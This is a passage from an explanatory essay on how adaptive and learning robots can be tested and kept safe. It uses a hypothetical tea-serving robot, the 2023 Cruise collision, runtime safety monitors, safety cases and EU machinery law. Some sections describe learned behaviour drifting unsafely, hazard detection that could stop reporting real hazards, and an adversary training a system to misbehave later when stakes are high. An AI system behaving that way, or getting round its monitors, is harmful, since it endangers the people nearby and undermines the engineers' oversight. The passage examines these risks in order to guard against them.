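In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such a model on six policies, with 90 matched real sessions for each. The model generated a video from each session's first image and the policy's movements, and the language model GPT-5 classified the robot's attempt in the video as a success or failure. Predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983 and differed by an average of 2.41 percentage points.

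The result is impressive, but a correlation based on six policies is imprecise, with a rough 95% interval from 0.84 to nearly 1. The movements also appear to come from the real sessions. If so, the model only had to predict the results of movements a robot had already made, and the policies didn't have to react to the generated images.

A high correlation doesn't require accurate predictions. If a model overestimated every policy's success rate by 20 percentage points, the correlation would still be 1. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, observes that predicted success rates don't always match real ones but still help to rank policies. The average error that Tu and colleagues found is too small for a bias of that size. Their model could still have predicted failure in the wrong sessions, because wrongly predicted successes and wrongly predicted failures cancel out in a success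 rate.

These models tend to be weakest at predicting failures, probably because their training data consists mostly of successful demonstrations. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested world models on 484 series of movements that had failed in a physics simulator. A model trained on the standard data predicted success for 80% of them. Further training on verified failures reduced this to an average of 38% across four versions, but in the version reported in detail, the share of successful movements wrongly predicted to fail rose from 31% to 38%. On another set of tasks, the same version wrongly predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures. It also predicted failure for 99% of the successes, so the 2.5% wasn't a sign of skill.

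*DreamTrue* (2026) found a similar bias. Its comparison model overestimated success most clearly for policies that rarely succeeded, because the generated videos showed completed tasks after failed grasps.

A model can also predict a policy's success rate correctly but be wrong about when the policy fails. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, tested how well seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. Even the model that tracked success rates best was poor at predicting the stage of a task at which each policy tended to fail. The researchers also looked for small changes to a scene that made a policy much less successful, such as moving a basket. In one set of simulated tasks, 95.2% of the models' predictions understated the effect of such changes. For the tea robot, a model like this might correctly predict 90% success overall but miss that most handovers fail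 once someone moves the armchair.

### Average success and rare harm

*GigaWorld-1* (2026), another paper on video models, argues that a good evaluator should preserve the real-world *risk profile* as well as success rates and rankings. But its main measure is agreement on success, which treats all failures alike. Suppose two tea robots each fail in 5% of handovers, one by holding on to the cup and the other by letting go too early. A perfect prediction of the success rate would be 95% for both, even though only the second robot spills tea on people.

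The errors are also far too large for predicting rare events. An average error of 2.41 percentage points corresponds to 24,100 handovers in a million, while the tea robot's earlier target was one scald in a million. Predictions with errors this large cannot show whether the robot meets that target. Good average predictions are still useful for choosing between policies, and they could rule out a robot that often fails.

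Simulation can do more to prevent rare harm when testers use it to look for dangerous sequences of events. The fast collision, the hand closing near a person and the software crash each turned up in one or two runs. Engineers could work on all three without knowing how often they would happen in a real workshop. They can also replay a dangerous sequence on the real robot with a dummy, to check that it can happen outside the simulation. But finding and fixing these sequences doesn't show how many others remain.

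### Assumptions that the methods share

Webster and colleagues suggest that results that don't quite agree can still support the same claim. If three methods put a robot's reliability at 92%, 93% and 98%, they all support the claim that it is at least 92%. This is reasonable if the methods have different flaws, but a shared flaw could make all three figures too high.

The BERT 2 study may well have made such a mistake by assuming a cooperative person in all three methods. The modelled person could not get distracted, the simulated one always followed the procedure, and the volunteers had practised and were trying to succeed. A distracted user could make the robot less reliable than any of the methods indicated. Combining methods helps most where their assumptions differ. The volunteers' gentle pulls, for example, mattered because neither the model nor the first simulation had included them.

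Webster and colleagues deliberately limited their claim to this typical use and described its conditions. The 88% figure applies to adults without a relevant disability who took an object from a fixed place after several practice runs. Eight out of ten of them had experience in robotics. A care home couldn't rely on this figure for residents with a tremor, but its engineers could use these conditions to decide what to test next, starting with people who pull weakly or look away.

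## How can a robot cope with a situation nobody tested?

Engineers can also test the robot with people who pull weakly or look away, but eventually someone will do something they didn't test, such as hand a full cup back to the tea robot. The robot will still respond somehow. A fixed program applies whichever rule happens to match, and nobody has checked whether that rule makes sense there. The best argument for adaptive robots is probably that fixed behaviour is just as untested in a new situation, and an adaptive robot at least responds to what is happening.

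### Adaptation within boundaries

In *Adaptation to the Unforeseen*, Vassev and Hinchey warn that if designers of driverless cars and other autonomous systems don't plan for uncertainty, those systems may be too rigid for their purpose, and that this rigidity can itself be unsafe. Leahy and colleagues see autonomy as necessary where nobody can predict the circumstances and there are too many variations to program a response to each.

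Vassev and Hinchey don't think a robot could adapt to everything. Its designers can't prepare it specifically for a situation they didn't foresee. They can prepare it for the surprises they can imagine, but they can't tell whether they have missed any, because the number of possible situations may be close to infinite. Testers have the same problem when they list situations to test, so adaptation by itself only moves the problem from the testers to the designers.

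Designers can prepare a robot for untested situations by defining classes of behaviour. In a new situation, the robot finds the class closest to what is required and picks a behaviour from it. Vassev and Hinchey add two restrictions. The robot should work in a context, such as a railway, that is narrow enough for designers to group the possible situations. It should also have fixed boundaries that prevent it from adapting in ways that might weaken properties such as safety, unless a human agrees.

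The boundaries matter because a robot can learn the wrong lesson. Vassev and Hinchey give the example of a spam filter whose user deletes certain emails after reading them. The filter classifies these emails as unwanted and starts to block them. A tea robot could make a similar mistake if it learned from an impatient tug on the cup to let go sooner. Vassev and Hinchey also worry that a system that adapts its own hazard detection could stop reporting a real hazard once its criteria had drifted.

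The paper acknowledges that engineers can't use model checking on behaviour that nobody foresaw, which leaves simulation under random conditions, and testing. The proposal therefore still depends partly on tests, even though it starts from their limits. The paper also states that 100% safe autonomy isn't possible.

Vassev and Hinchey's worked example is less convincing than their general argument. They give a driverless car rules such as slowing to 20 mph near a school, or turning off the engine if the brakes malfunction near pedestrians. Both rules are programmed responses to situations somebody foresaw, and the second may be a poor one, since a car without brakes can keep rolling after its engine stops. Vassev and Hinchey report no experiments, so evidence that adaptation works has to come from elsewhere.

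That evidence is easier to judge once we know what was new about the situation. A cup heavier than any in the tests is a new value of a known factor, weight, while a person fainting with a hand on the cup is a new kind of event. A robot may cope with the heavy cup by gripping harder, but to cope with the faint it has to detect that this is no longer a handover.

### Recovering from damage

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, gave a six-legged robot a way to recover from damage without diagnosing it. The method has four steps:

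1. Before the robot goes into use, a computer simulates millions of gaits for the undamaged robot. It sorts them by how much of the time each leg touches the ground, with five possible values per leg. That makes 5^6 = 15,625 slots, and the search filled about 13,000 of them with the fastest gait it could find for each.
2. When the robot measures a drop in its walking speed, it selects a gait that the simulation predicts will be fast, and tries it.
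3. It corrects the prediction for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg drop too.
4. It stops searching when it finds a gait that achieves more than 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

The third step makes the method fast, because one failed attempt can rule out a whole family of gaits. Cully and colleagues damaged a real robot in four ways, and also tested it undamaged and with a makeshift repair to one leg. They ran the method 40 times in each condition and compared it with a standard hand-designed gait.

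| Condition | Standard gait | Median speed after trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg half its length | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

A damaged robot typically needed eight attempts and 66 seconds to find a new gait. The method also worked on a robot arm with 14 kinds of damage, usually in less than 30 seconds.

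This is good evidence that a robot can handle a new kind of event, because the simulation contained only an intact robot and nothing in the preparation dealt with a missing leg. But the method relies on the robot being able to measure how badly it is doing, and on failed attempts being harmless. The walking robot met both conditions, since a failed attempt led only to a few seconds of poor walking. A tea robot might not. If its force sensor broke, it might not detect any problem until the tea had spilled. It also could not safely try eight different ways of handing over hot tea, because a failed attempt could scald someone.

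*Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery* (Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret, 2016) describes a later method that removes the need to return the robot to a starting position after each attempt. The robots recovered most of their ability to walk while carrying on with their task among obstacles, without human help. If people were among the obstacles, somebody would have to limit what the robot may try.

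### Adjusting to the ground within a second

A robot that steps on oil doesn't have a minute to experiment. In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) developed a faster method for a 12 kg four-legged robot, training two neural networks entirely in simulation.

The first network controls the legs. During training it receives 17 numbers that no real robot would have, describing the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the height of the ground. Another small network compresses these into eight numbers, which the first network uses to adjust its steps.

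The second network learns to estimate those eight numbers from the last half second of commands and movements. This works because the same command moves a leg differently on ice than on carpet. On the real robot, the network updates its estimate ten times a second, and the controller acts on it a hundred times a second. Both networks stay fixed during use and only the estimate changes, so earlier tests are easier to apply to this robot than to one that keeps learning.

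Kumar and colleagues compared several controllers in simulation, under conditions slightly more extreme than those in training:

| Controller | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Same method, adaptation switched off | 52.1% |
| Trained to cope with all conditions without estimating them | 62.4% |
| With adaptation | 73.5% |
| Given the true conditions | 76.2% |

Adaptation achieved almost nine tenths of the improvement that perfect information would have brought. But the first two rows show that a robot with its adaptation switched off did worse than one that had never had it, so a fault in the estimate could make an adaptive robot less reliable than a simpler one.

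The real robot carried up to 12 kg with a high success rate, although it had trained with loads of only up to 6 kg. It crossed an oily patch in 90% of attempts and walked down steps on a hiking trail in 70%, without having trained on stairs. It never fell on sand or mud. The samples were small, with only five trials for each indoor task. By the same formula as for the tea robot, five successes out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

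Even in new surroundings such as stairs and mud, the controller mostly dealt with familiar events: a foot slipped, sank or landed lower than usual. In effect, the method turned new surroundings into new values of known factors. Kumar and colleagues say that training should cover the situations the robot will meet. The robot had no camera, and it sometimes failed after a sudden drop on the stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

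The trials with heavy loads also show that a robot's success at a task doesn't fully measure its safety. With more than 8 kg on its back and no adaptation, the robot stopped making progress but rarely fell. That might be safer for people nearby than a fall.

### Deciding who gives way

People vary in how willing they are to change the way they do a task. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017), a robot estimates this willingness in its partner. In the paper's example, a person and a robot carry a table through a door. The job goes better if the robot faces the door, because its sensor can then see the way, but the person may prefer to turn the table the other way round.

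The model gives each person an *adaptability*, α, which is the probability of switching to the robot's strategy at the next step. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to five values of α: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. It turns the table its own way and registers the response. In a simplified version, a person who refuses to switch does so with probability 1 − α, so the probabilities change like this:

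| | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| After one refusal | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| After two refusals | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% |

As the estimate of α falls, insisting becomes less worthwhile, and eventually the robot gives way. If the person switches instead, the robot keeps to the better strategy.

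Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this online with 69 people, who chose which way to turn the table and then watched videos of the result. All of them had initially preferred the worse strategy. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% switched to the better strategy, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because the two groups had only 46 people in total. A rough 95% interval is 3 to 57 percentage points. People also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than one that always insisted.

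The robot could misread people when its model of them was too simple. In an earlier pilot with 30 people, it treated each person as remembering only the previous step. In 23% of cases, the person and the robot kept switching at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. When the person went back to their original choice, the robot mistook this for willingness to follow it and insisted even more. The team fixed the problem by extending the assumed memory to three steps, but only after seeing it happen.

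*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) describes a related experiment in which people used a joystick to steer a real robot arm and clear a table. Such an arm could ignore its user, since only the arm moves anything, so the method penalizes disagreement. With 51 participants, the adaptive arm did better than one that always followed the user's choice, and trust remained high. In *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty* (Mahmud, Li and Wang, 2025), the robot's estimate of a person's stubbornness can change over time. The robot leads until the person's preferred path conflicts with its own and this estimate passes a threshold. The study gathered feedback from 20 people, but the evidence of better performance comes from simulations.

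These methods handle new values of a known factor. The tea robot could use a similar estimate to track how carefully a person takes the cup as the months go by. But the designers have to supply the possible strategies and decide which is best. In the table experiment, people could only turn the table one way or the other, and the model has no way to represent a person who lets go because of chest pain.

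### Knowing when to ask

A robot that can't work out what to do could ask someone. But the language models that many robots use for planning can be confidently wrong. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses a statistical method called *conformal prediction* to decide when a robot should ask.

Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The robot's language model proposes four possible actions, and the program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model gives each option a score between 0 and 1. The robot keeps every option whose score is above a threshold. If only one remains, it goes ahead. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

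The threshold comes from examples with known answers. Ren and colleagues used 400 of them and, for each one, subtracted the correct option's score from 1. To keep the correct option with a probability of at least 85%, the basic method sorts the results from lowest to highest and takes the 341st. If that number is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.2. Ren and colleagues made the threshold a little more cautious, to be 99% sure of meeting the 85% target with their particular set of examples.

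The guarantee holds even if the model's scores are poor, but a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. With GPT-3.5, an older language model, the robot would have needed help in 86% of kitchen tasks instead of 67%.

Two of the experiments used real robots. In one, an arm used partial information about a person's tastes to sort toy food. In the other, a mobile robot picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen.

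| | Food sorting | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 75% | 85% |
| Correct plan | 76% | 87% |
| Task completed | 74% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the robot asked for help | 92% | 67% |
| Task completed without any help | 38% | 51% |

Asking for help made the robots much more successful, and they chose correct plans about as often as guaranteed. But the kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the guarantee covers the plan and not the movements. The guarantee also holds only if the program has a correct description of the objects and the person answers truthfully.

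Guaranteeing that a harm is rare takes far more examples. With N examples, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/(N + 1) unless the robot keeps every option and asks every time. With 400 examples, the limit is about 0.25%. For the tea robot's target of one scald in a million handovers, the team would need 999,999 examples. At the rate Ren and colleagues report for simple tasks, labelling them would take about 3,750 hours.

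The guarantee applies to new situations drawn from the same population as the examples, such as a new mixture of bowls in the same sort of kitchen. It doesn't cover kinds of events that the examples never included, which is where the tea robot would need it most. The robot may still ask for help in such an event, but it will go ahead without asking if the model gives a high score to one wrong option and low scores to the rest. Some events, such as a grip that fails while the robot is letting go, also leave no time to ask.

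### Robots that learn from practice

These four methods date from 2014 to 2023, and newer robots have a much broader range of skills. Robots controlled by vision-language-action models can now fold laundry or make coffee. Until recently, such models learned mostly by imitating human demonstrations. In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), a team at the American start-up Physical Intelligence let one improve through its own attempts.

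In each round of training, the robot attempts a task many times, people record whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert sometimes takes over to correct a mistake. A second neural network then learns to estimate how far the robot is from finishing. If the estimate improves more than expected after a movement, the movement gets a positive label; otherwise it gets a negative one. The team retrains the robot's model on all the labeled movements, then runs it with the label set to positive.

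This more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, which were making espresso and folding varied laundry. The robot made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours. It succeeded in over 90% of attempts at every task except the varied laundry. These gains make the robot much more useful, but one failure in every ten or twenty attempts would be far too many for a robot handling hot tea.

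The robot did not improve steadily. When it practised assembling cardboard boxes, it completed fewer per hour after the first round than before it, so releasing the model then, on the assumption that practice helps, would have been a mistake. After the second round it completed about twice as many. Each round consisted of 600 attempts alone and 360 with an expert ready to step in.

Amin and colleagues also tried to remove a single fault. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, but after two rounds of 600 attempts it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. It could practise on this fault because the fault was common. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 handovers has an 89% chance of not occurring at all in 1,200 attempts, which would leave the robot with nothing to learn from. When the fault does occur, it may scald someone before the robot can learn to avoid it.

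The robot doesn't change while it works, so engineers can validate each version between rounds, as Gao and colleagues recommend. This fits fairly well with Vassev and Hinchey's demand for human control, but it also means the robot can't learn how to handle an emergency while it is happening. People still had to judge each attempt, correct mistakes and put everything back in place for the next attempt.

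Later models are better at tasks they haven't practised. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that follows instructions for tasks that were not in its training data, uses unfamiliar kitchen appliances, and folds laundry with a type of robot for which the company had no laundry data. The company calls these the first signs of an ability to recombine skills, which The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* compares to the way a language model recombines pieces of text. The company has also recently added memory, which it says lets robots do complex tasks that take more than ten minutes.

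Progress seems to carry over to commercial use. Physical Intelligence quotes a customer that packs online orders as saying that reliability improved significantly with each new generation of models, but the testimonial includes no failure rates.

A robot that can recombine skills can do more than cope with a new value of a known factor. It can work an unfamiliar coffee machine with movements it learned elsewhere, but someone has still told it what to achieve. When a person faints during a handover, nobody gives a new instruction, and the robot has to detect that the old one no longer applies. Being good at unfamiliar tasks is only weak evidence that a robot can do this.

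### The collision in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked but hit her at about 19 mph before stopping. It then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to their report, which Cruise published in January 2024, it happened like this:

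1. Just before the impact, the car's lidar, which measures distances with laser light, had a clear view of little more than the woman's raised leg.
2. The collision software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, and classified the crash as a side impact.
3. The programmed response to such an impact was to pull over out of traffic, so the car moved off with her underneath.
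4. A camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time. The software briefly detected her legs but didn't classify or track them.
5. The car finally stopped because it registered abnormal wheel speeds, not because it had recognised that she was there.

Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some sort of impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

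Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump from the side, since a stationary car in traffic can cause another crash. The designers had foreseen collisions and chosen a reasonable response to this type, but they hadn't prepared the car for a collision that its software would assign to the wrong type. This supports Vassev and Hinchey's claim that designers can't foresee everything. It's also a problem for their solution, because the car roughly followed it when it put an unfamiliar event into a known category and picked a response that suited the category.

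A fixed boundary might have protected the woman, but only if it didn't depend on the same mistaken classification. "Never drive on with a person under the car" would have failed, because the software hadn't registered that anyone was there. In hindsight, it is easy to write a cruder rule that could have worked, such as staying put after any collision if a pedestrian was close by a moment earlier and is no longer in view.

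The car's response was programmed, so the case isn't direct evidence against robots that learn or adapt. But the four earlier methods probably wouldn't have helped. Trial and error could not have been used, and a model of the woman's willingness to cooperate would have been irrelevant. A rule for asking for help applies when several options seem plausible, but the software had selected only one. Rapid adjustment to the ground could even have made things worse. Kumar and colleagues' robot pushes forcefully through plants that catch its feet, and a car that compensated for resistance in the same way might have dragged the woman further.

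Learning from experience would have come too late to help her. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay where they were after a crash like this one. It estimated that, with the old software, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet would have to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering one.

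Leahy and colleagues want robots to distinguish being outside their operating conditions from having a model that misrepresents those conditions. They note that neither runtime monitors nor existing methods for spotting unusual inputs can reliably detect when a model no longer matches reality. The Cruise car was on an ordinary city street, well within the conditions it was built for, but its model of what had just happened was wrong. Staying put would have been right in this case, but Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* explains that it isn't a safe default for every robot, since a humanoid collapses if someone cuts its power.

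## Does learning after release undo the tests a robot has passed?

Any software update can weaken the evidence from earlier tests, but engineers know when they release one and can test the new version first. A robot that learns in someone's home may change every day with no engineer present. The objection is that its test results are direct evidence only about the version engineers tested, and the robot has since changed.

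This is awkward for anyone who wants robots to learn because testing is incomplete, since the learning makes the testing more incomplete.

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, point out that engineers trace every requirement of ordinary safety-critical software to a test. Software that learns from examples has no such list of requirements, so its training data takes their place. They conclude that the data is itself safety-critical, and that a moderately rare case missing from it may lead to behaviour nobody expects. Their subject is driverless cars, but the argument applies to any trained system. It is especially troubling for a robot that keeps learning, because every handover then adds to its requirements without anyone reviewing them. The earlier checks that the requirements were right (validation) would no longer cover the robot, and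 neither would the checks that it met them (verification).

Testing can change a robot that learns. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, written for the US Air Force's research laboratory, that a learning system adapts to the test inputs. If the tea robot learned from each of its 75 tests, their order might matter, and 75 tests have about 2.5 × 10^109 possible orders. Testers can avoid this by switching the learning off, which Tate and colleagues suggest as a way to get a baseline. But the baseline describes a robot without experience, and every robot in use will have gained some after a few months.

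### Adjusting and learning

Some adaptive robots hardly have this problem. Tate and colleagues describe an engine that adjusts its mixture of fuel and air. If it sets the mixture from the temperature by a fixed rule, it only adapts. If it also records its fuel consumption and revises the numbers in the rule, it learns, and testers have to try it at several levels of experience and examine how it revises those numbers. If it keeps refining the rule itself, using everything it measures, it may rely on relationships that ordinary testing doesn't reveal.

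Suppose the tea robot lets go when the person's pull on the cup passes a threshold. A fixed program sets this threshold according to the cup's weight, from 2 to 5 newtons in steps of 0.1, which gives 31 settings. Running all 75 tests at every setting would mean 2,325 runs, or just under 39 hours at one a minute. The robot can't reach any other setting, and it returns to the same one whenever it carries the same cup. Kumar and colleagues' four-legged robot is a more complex example, because its networks stay fixed while its estimate of the ground changes.

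A neural network that retrains itself has far more possible versions. If it had only 100 weights, and each could move up or down by one fixed step, there would be 2^100, or about 10^30, possible versions. Real networks have millions of weights or more.

The difference is one of degree, since a learning algorithm is a fixed program too. How much of a robot's behaviour learning can change matters more than whether the robot learns. If the tea robot learned its threshold from experience but could never set it outside the range from 2 to 5 newtons, testers could still try all 31 settings.

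### One user's habits and a visitor

The robot leaves the factory set to let go when it feels a pull of 5 newtons. The resident of one home pulls gently, as some of BERT 2's volunteers did, so the robot often holds on too long. The resident then tugs harder, and the tea spills once in 200 handovers. The robot learns to let go at 2 newtons, and the resident's spills drop to one in 1,000 handovers.

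A visitor pulls normally but tends to nudge the cup before getting hold of it. At 5 newtons the robot ignores the nudge, and visitors have one spill in 1,000 handovers. At 2 newtons it mistakes the nudge for a pull, and they have one in 50. If visitors take 2% of the tea, 10,000 cups turn out like this:

| | Cups | Spills at 5 newtons | Spills at 2 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 9,800 | 49 | about 10 |
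| Visitors | 200 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 49 | about 14 |

The robot's overall record has improved a great deal, but it is now 20 times as dangerous to visitors. Its own experience would hardly reveal this, because at four cups a day it spills tea on a visitor only about once every 625 days. The factory's tests on newcomers were accurate for the 5-newton robot, but they don't describe the robot as it is now.

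One simple remedy is to store the learned threshold under the resident's name and use 5 newtons for everyone else. This works as long as the robot can tell who is reaching for the cup, which may be hard if a visitor is sitting in the resident's armchair in dim light.

Tate and colleagues also worry that an adversary could train a system while little is at stake, so that it behaves badly later when a lot is. The tea robot could learn similar behavior without an adversary, for example from a grandchild who plays tug-of-war with it using an empty cup.

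### Freezing the model

The most direct answer to the objection is to stop the robot from learning on its own. The robot collects data, but its model doesn't change until the manufacturer has retrained it, tested it and released an update. The robot in the home therefore runs the same version that was tested.

Freezing also lets robots pool their evidence. The thousand tea robots could count their 3 million handovers together because they were identical. If each learned from its own household, they would no longer be identical, and each would need more than 2,000 years to complete that many handovers at four cups a day.

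Until the next update, the resident has to put up with spills that the robot would have learned to avoid, about three if the update is six months away. The update may not help, because a single threshold for every home can't suit both weak and normal pulls. The manufacturer could let a carer choose a threshold from a tested range, which would give the resident most of the benefit of learning without the robot having to learn.

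Freezing a robot's model also doesn't stop people from changing how they behave around it. If someone starts taking the cup while watching television, the old test results become less relevant even though the robot hasn't changed. I still expect most manufacturers to start with frozen models, but even then the test results would need an expiry date.

### Learning inside fixed limits

Another reply is to let the robot learn but to put a monitor it can't change between the learned software and the motors. Koopman and Wagner propose a monitor that uses no machine learning and shuts the machine down if an output or a state is unsafe. Only the monitor has to meet the safety requirements, so a mistake by the learned software makes the machine less useful but not dangerous. They report significant success with this design, for example in a monitor that shut down an unmanned vehicle when it went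 too fast.

For the tea robot, the rule could be:

open = request AND permit

The learned software sends the request, but the monitor gives the permit only while the sensors measure a pull of at least 5 newtons. The gripper therefore never opens at a weaker measured pull, whatever the robot has learned. This proof assumes nothing about the learned software, so it covers all 10^30 versions of it.

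The monitor is probably the best answer to the objection for rules that engineers can state this simply. But it also prevents the robot from learning to respond to the resident's gentle pull. Lowering the limit to 2 newtons would help the resident but remove the protection for visitors. The monitor forces the engineers to decide before release whose risk to accept, although it doesn't resolve the conflict.

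The proof also covers only the measured pull, not the person's hold on the cup. A robot that learned to offer the cup faster might startle people into snatching at it, and a snatch can pull with more than 5 newtons even without a firm grip. Koopman and Wagner acknowledge that engineers need to be clever in defining what "safe" means.

Shutting down can be dangerous too. Koopman and Wagner suggest handing control to simpler software with one short task, which for a car is to stop or reach the side of the road within seconds. The tea robot's equivalent might be to keep hold of the cup and back away slowly. They see certifying the learned software as a hard, unsolved problem, but they think existing software safety methods could cover a system with this structure.

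### Testing again after every change

A *regression suite* is a set of tests that engineers repeat after each change to check that it hasn't broken anything. These tests often compare new outputs with old ones. That doesn't work for a learning robot because its outputs ought to change, so testers have to define which behaviour is acceptable. Tate and colleagues call a model of the desired behaviour a *normative oracle*.

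A test suite could have caught the visitor problem. If one in 50 handovers to visitors causes a spill, 149 simulated handovers have a 95% chance of including at least one spill. But somebody would have had to include visitors in the suite and make them nudge the cup before taking it.

How often the robot changes matters as much as how good the test suite is. Suppose each new version has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous fault, and the suite catches 95% of such faults. The chance that at least one faulty version passes the tests in a year is about 0.2% with four releases, and about 17% with a new version every night. This may overstate the difference, because a quarterly release changes more at once and so may be more likely to contain a fault. Even so, a suite that is good enough for a manufacturer's updates may be too weak for nightly learning.

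Koopman and Wagner also recommend *fault injection*, deliberately feeding the software bad data such as outdated sensor readings or a clock that runs backwards. In their experience, it commonly finds defects that extensive field testing missed. It takes little effort to repeat on every version, but it cannot rule out rare harm, because even after 2,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.15%.

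### Keeping the safety case up to date

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Leahy and colleagues describe the introduction of safety cases as a shift from following general standards to gathering evidence about a particular system. They also cite a proposal for *dynamic assurance cases*, which track requirements and related information that may change after release.

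For the tea robot, engineers could link each assumption in the safety case to data from the home:

| Assumption | Data that could contradict it |
|---|---|
| The threshold stays between 4 and 5 newtons | The robot's current settings |
| Visitors take less than 5% of the cups | Handovers to people the robot doesn't recognise |
| A hand that closes on the cup stays closed for two seconds | Force-sensor recordings |
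| The robot lets go too early less than once in 1,000 handovers | A count of early releases |

The table's first line would have shown the change to 2 newtons on the day it happened, long before a visitor got wet. The third line detects a change in the person, which freezing the model can't do. Such a table might have helped Uber before the Tempe crash, because Uber's operators routinely met pedestrians whom its software didn't account for.

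The table covers only assumptions that somebody wrote down, and someone also has to decide what happens when one fails. Tate and colleagues compare approval to a licence that has restrictions and renewals, and sometimes allows more freedom as experience grows. They want the system to be monitored while it is in use, and recalled if it gets too close to its limits. But until a problem shows up in the data, the people in the home bear the risk.

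### A robot that checks itself

Leahy and colleagues would like the robot to do some of this work. If it has learned something new or its surroundings have changed, it should determine how far the change has weakened its original verification and respond, for example by warning its users that it is less reliable. It would need a record of its verification that it can reason about. The tea robot would have to link its threshold to the tests at 5 newtons and recognise that those tests no longer apply at 2.

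A more ambitious version is a *self-reverifying* robot, which runs new simulations or tests on itself to bring its verification up to date. Leahy and colleagues point out that someone must then verify the re-verifier. A second checker could do it, but that checker would need verifying too, and so on. Tate and colleagues make the same point about runtime monitors.

The regress is most serious if the checker also learns, because Vassev and Hinchey's fear that a robot's hazard detection could drift would then apply to the checker too. If the checker never changes, engineers can verify it once, before release, and the regress stops. It helps if the checker is small. For instance, a large program might search for a proof that the robot's new settings obey a rule, while a small fixed program only confirms that each step is valid.

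A fixed checker can become outdated as the home changes. A re-verifier that tests the robot in a simulation of last year's living room could approve a threshold that fails with the new armchair. A robot that only warns people when it has moved outside its tested settings is much more realistic, and it needs little more than the first line of the table above.

### What European law requires

The main European law on this is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. It has rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the term covers a frozen neural network or only one that keeps learning.

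Manufacturers of such machines have several specific duties:

- Their risk assessment must include hazards that they can foresee, at the time of sale, from the way they intend the machine's behaviour to evolve.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data about their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must keep it for a year.
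- Where relevant, the machine must respond appropriately to people and explain its planned actions in a way operators can understand.

The European Union's general rules in effect allow robots to learn only within fixed limits. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this explicitly includes the learning phase. If spilling hot tea in a visitor's lap counts as a hazard, the tea robot could not lawfully teach itself the 2-newton threshold. A log of safety software versions must also remain available for five years after each upload.

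An outside body must assess safety components that rely on self-evolving, machine-learned behaviour to ensure a safety function. It must also assess such systems when they are built into a machine, but the assessment then covers only those systems. A European Parliament summary confirms that this assessment is compulsory. A tea robot would probably need it if the robot learned when a grip is firm enough, but probably not if it learned only its route from the kitchen and a fixed monitor controlled the gripper. This gives manufacturers a good reason to adopt a design like Koopman and Wagner's.

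The law accepts a risk assessment, fixed limits and records in place of complete tests, with an outside check where learning affects a safety function. The weak point is that this relies on the manufacturer to foresee the risks. A manufacturer who never thought of visitors could write an honest risk assessment that leaves them out.

The Regulation also excludes motor vehicles and many household appliances that fall under other European rules. It would probably cover a tea robot for a care home, but might not cover one for private homes.

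### Machinery and the AI Act

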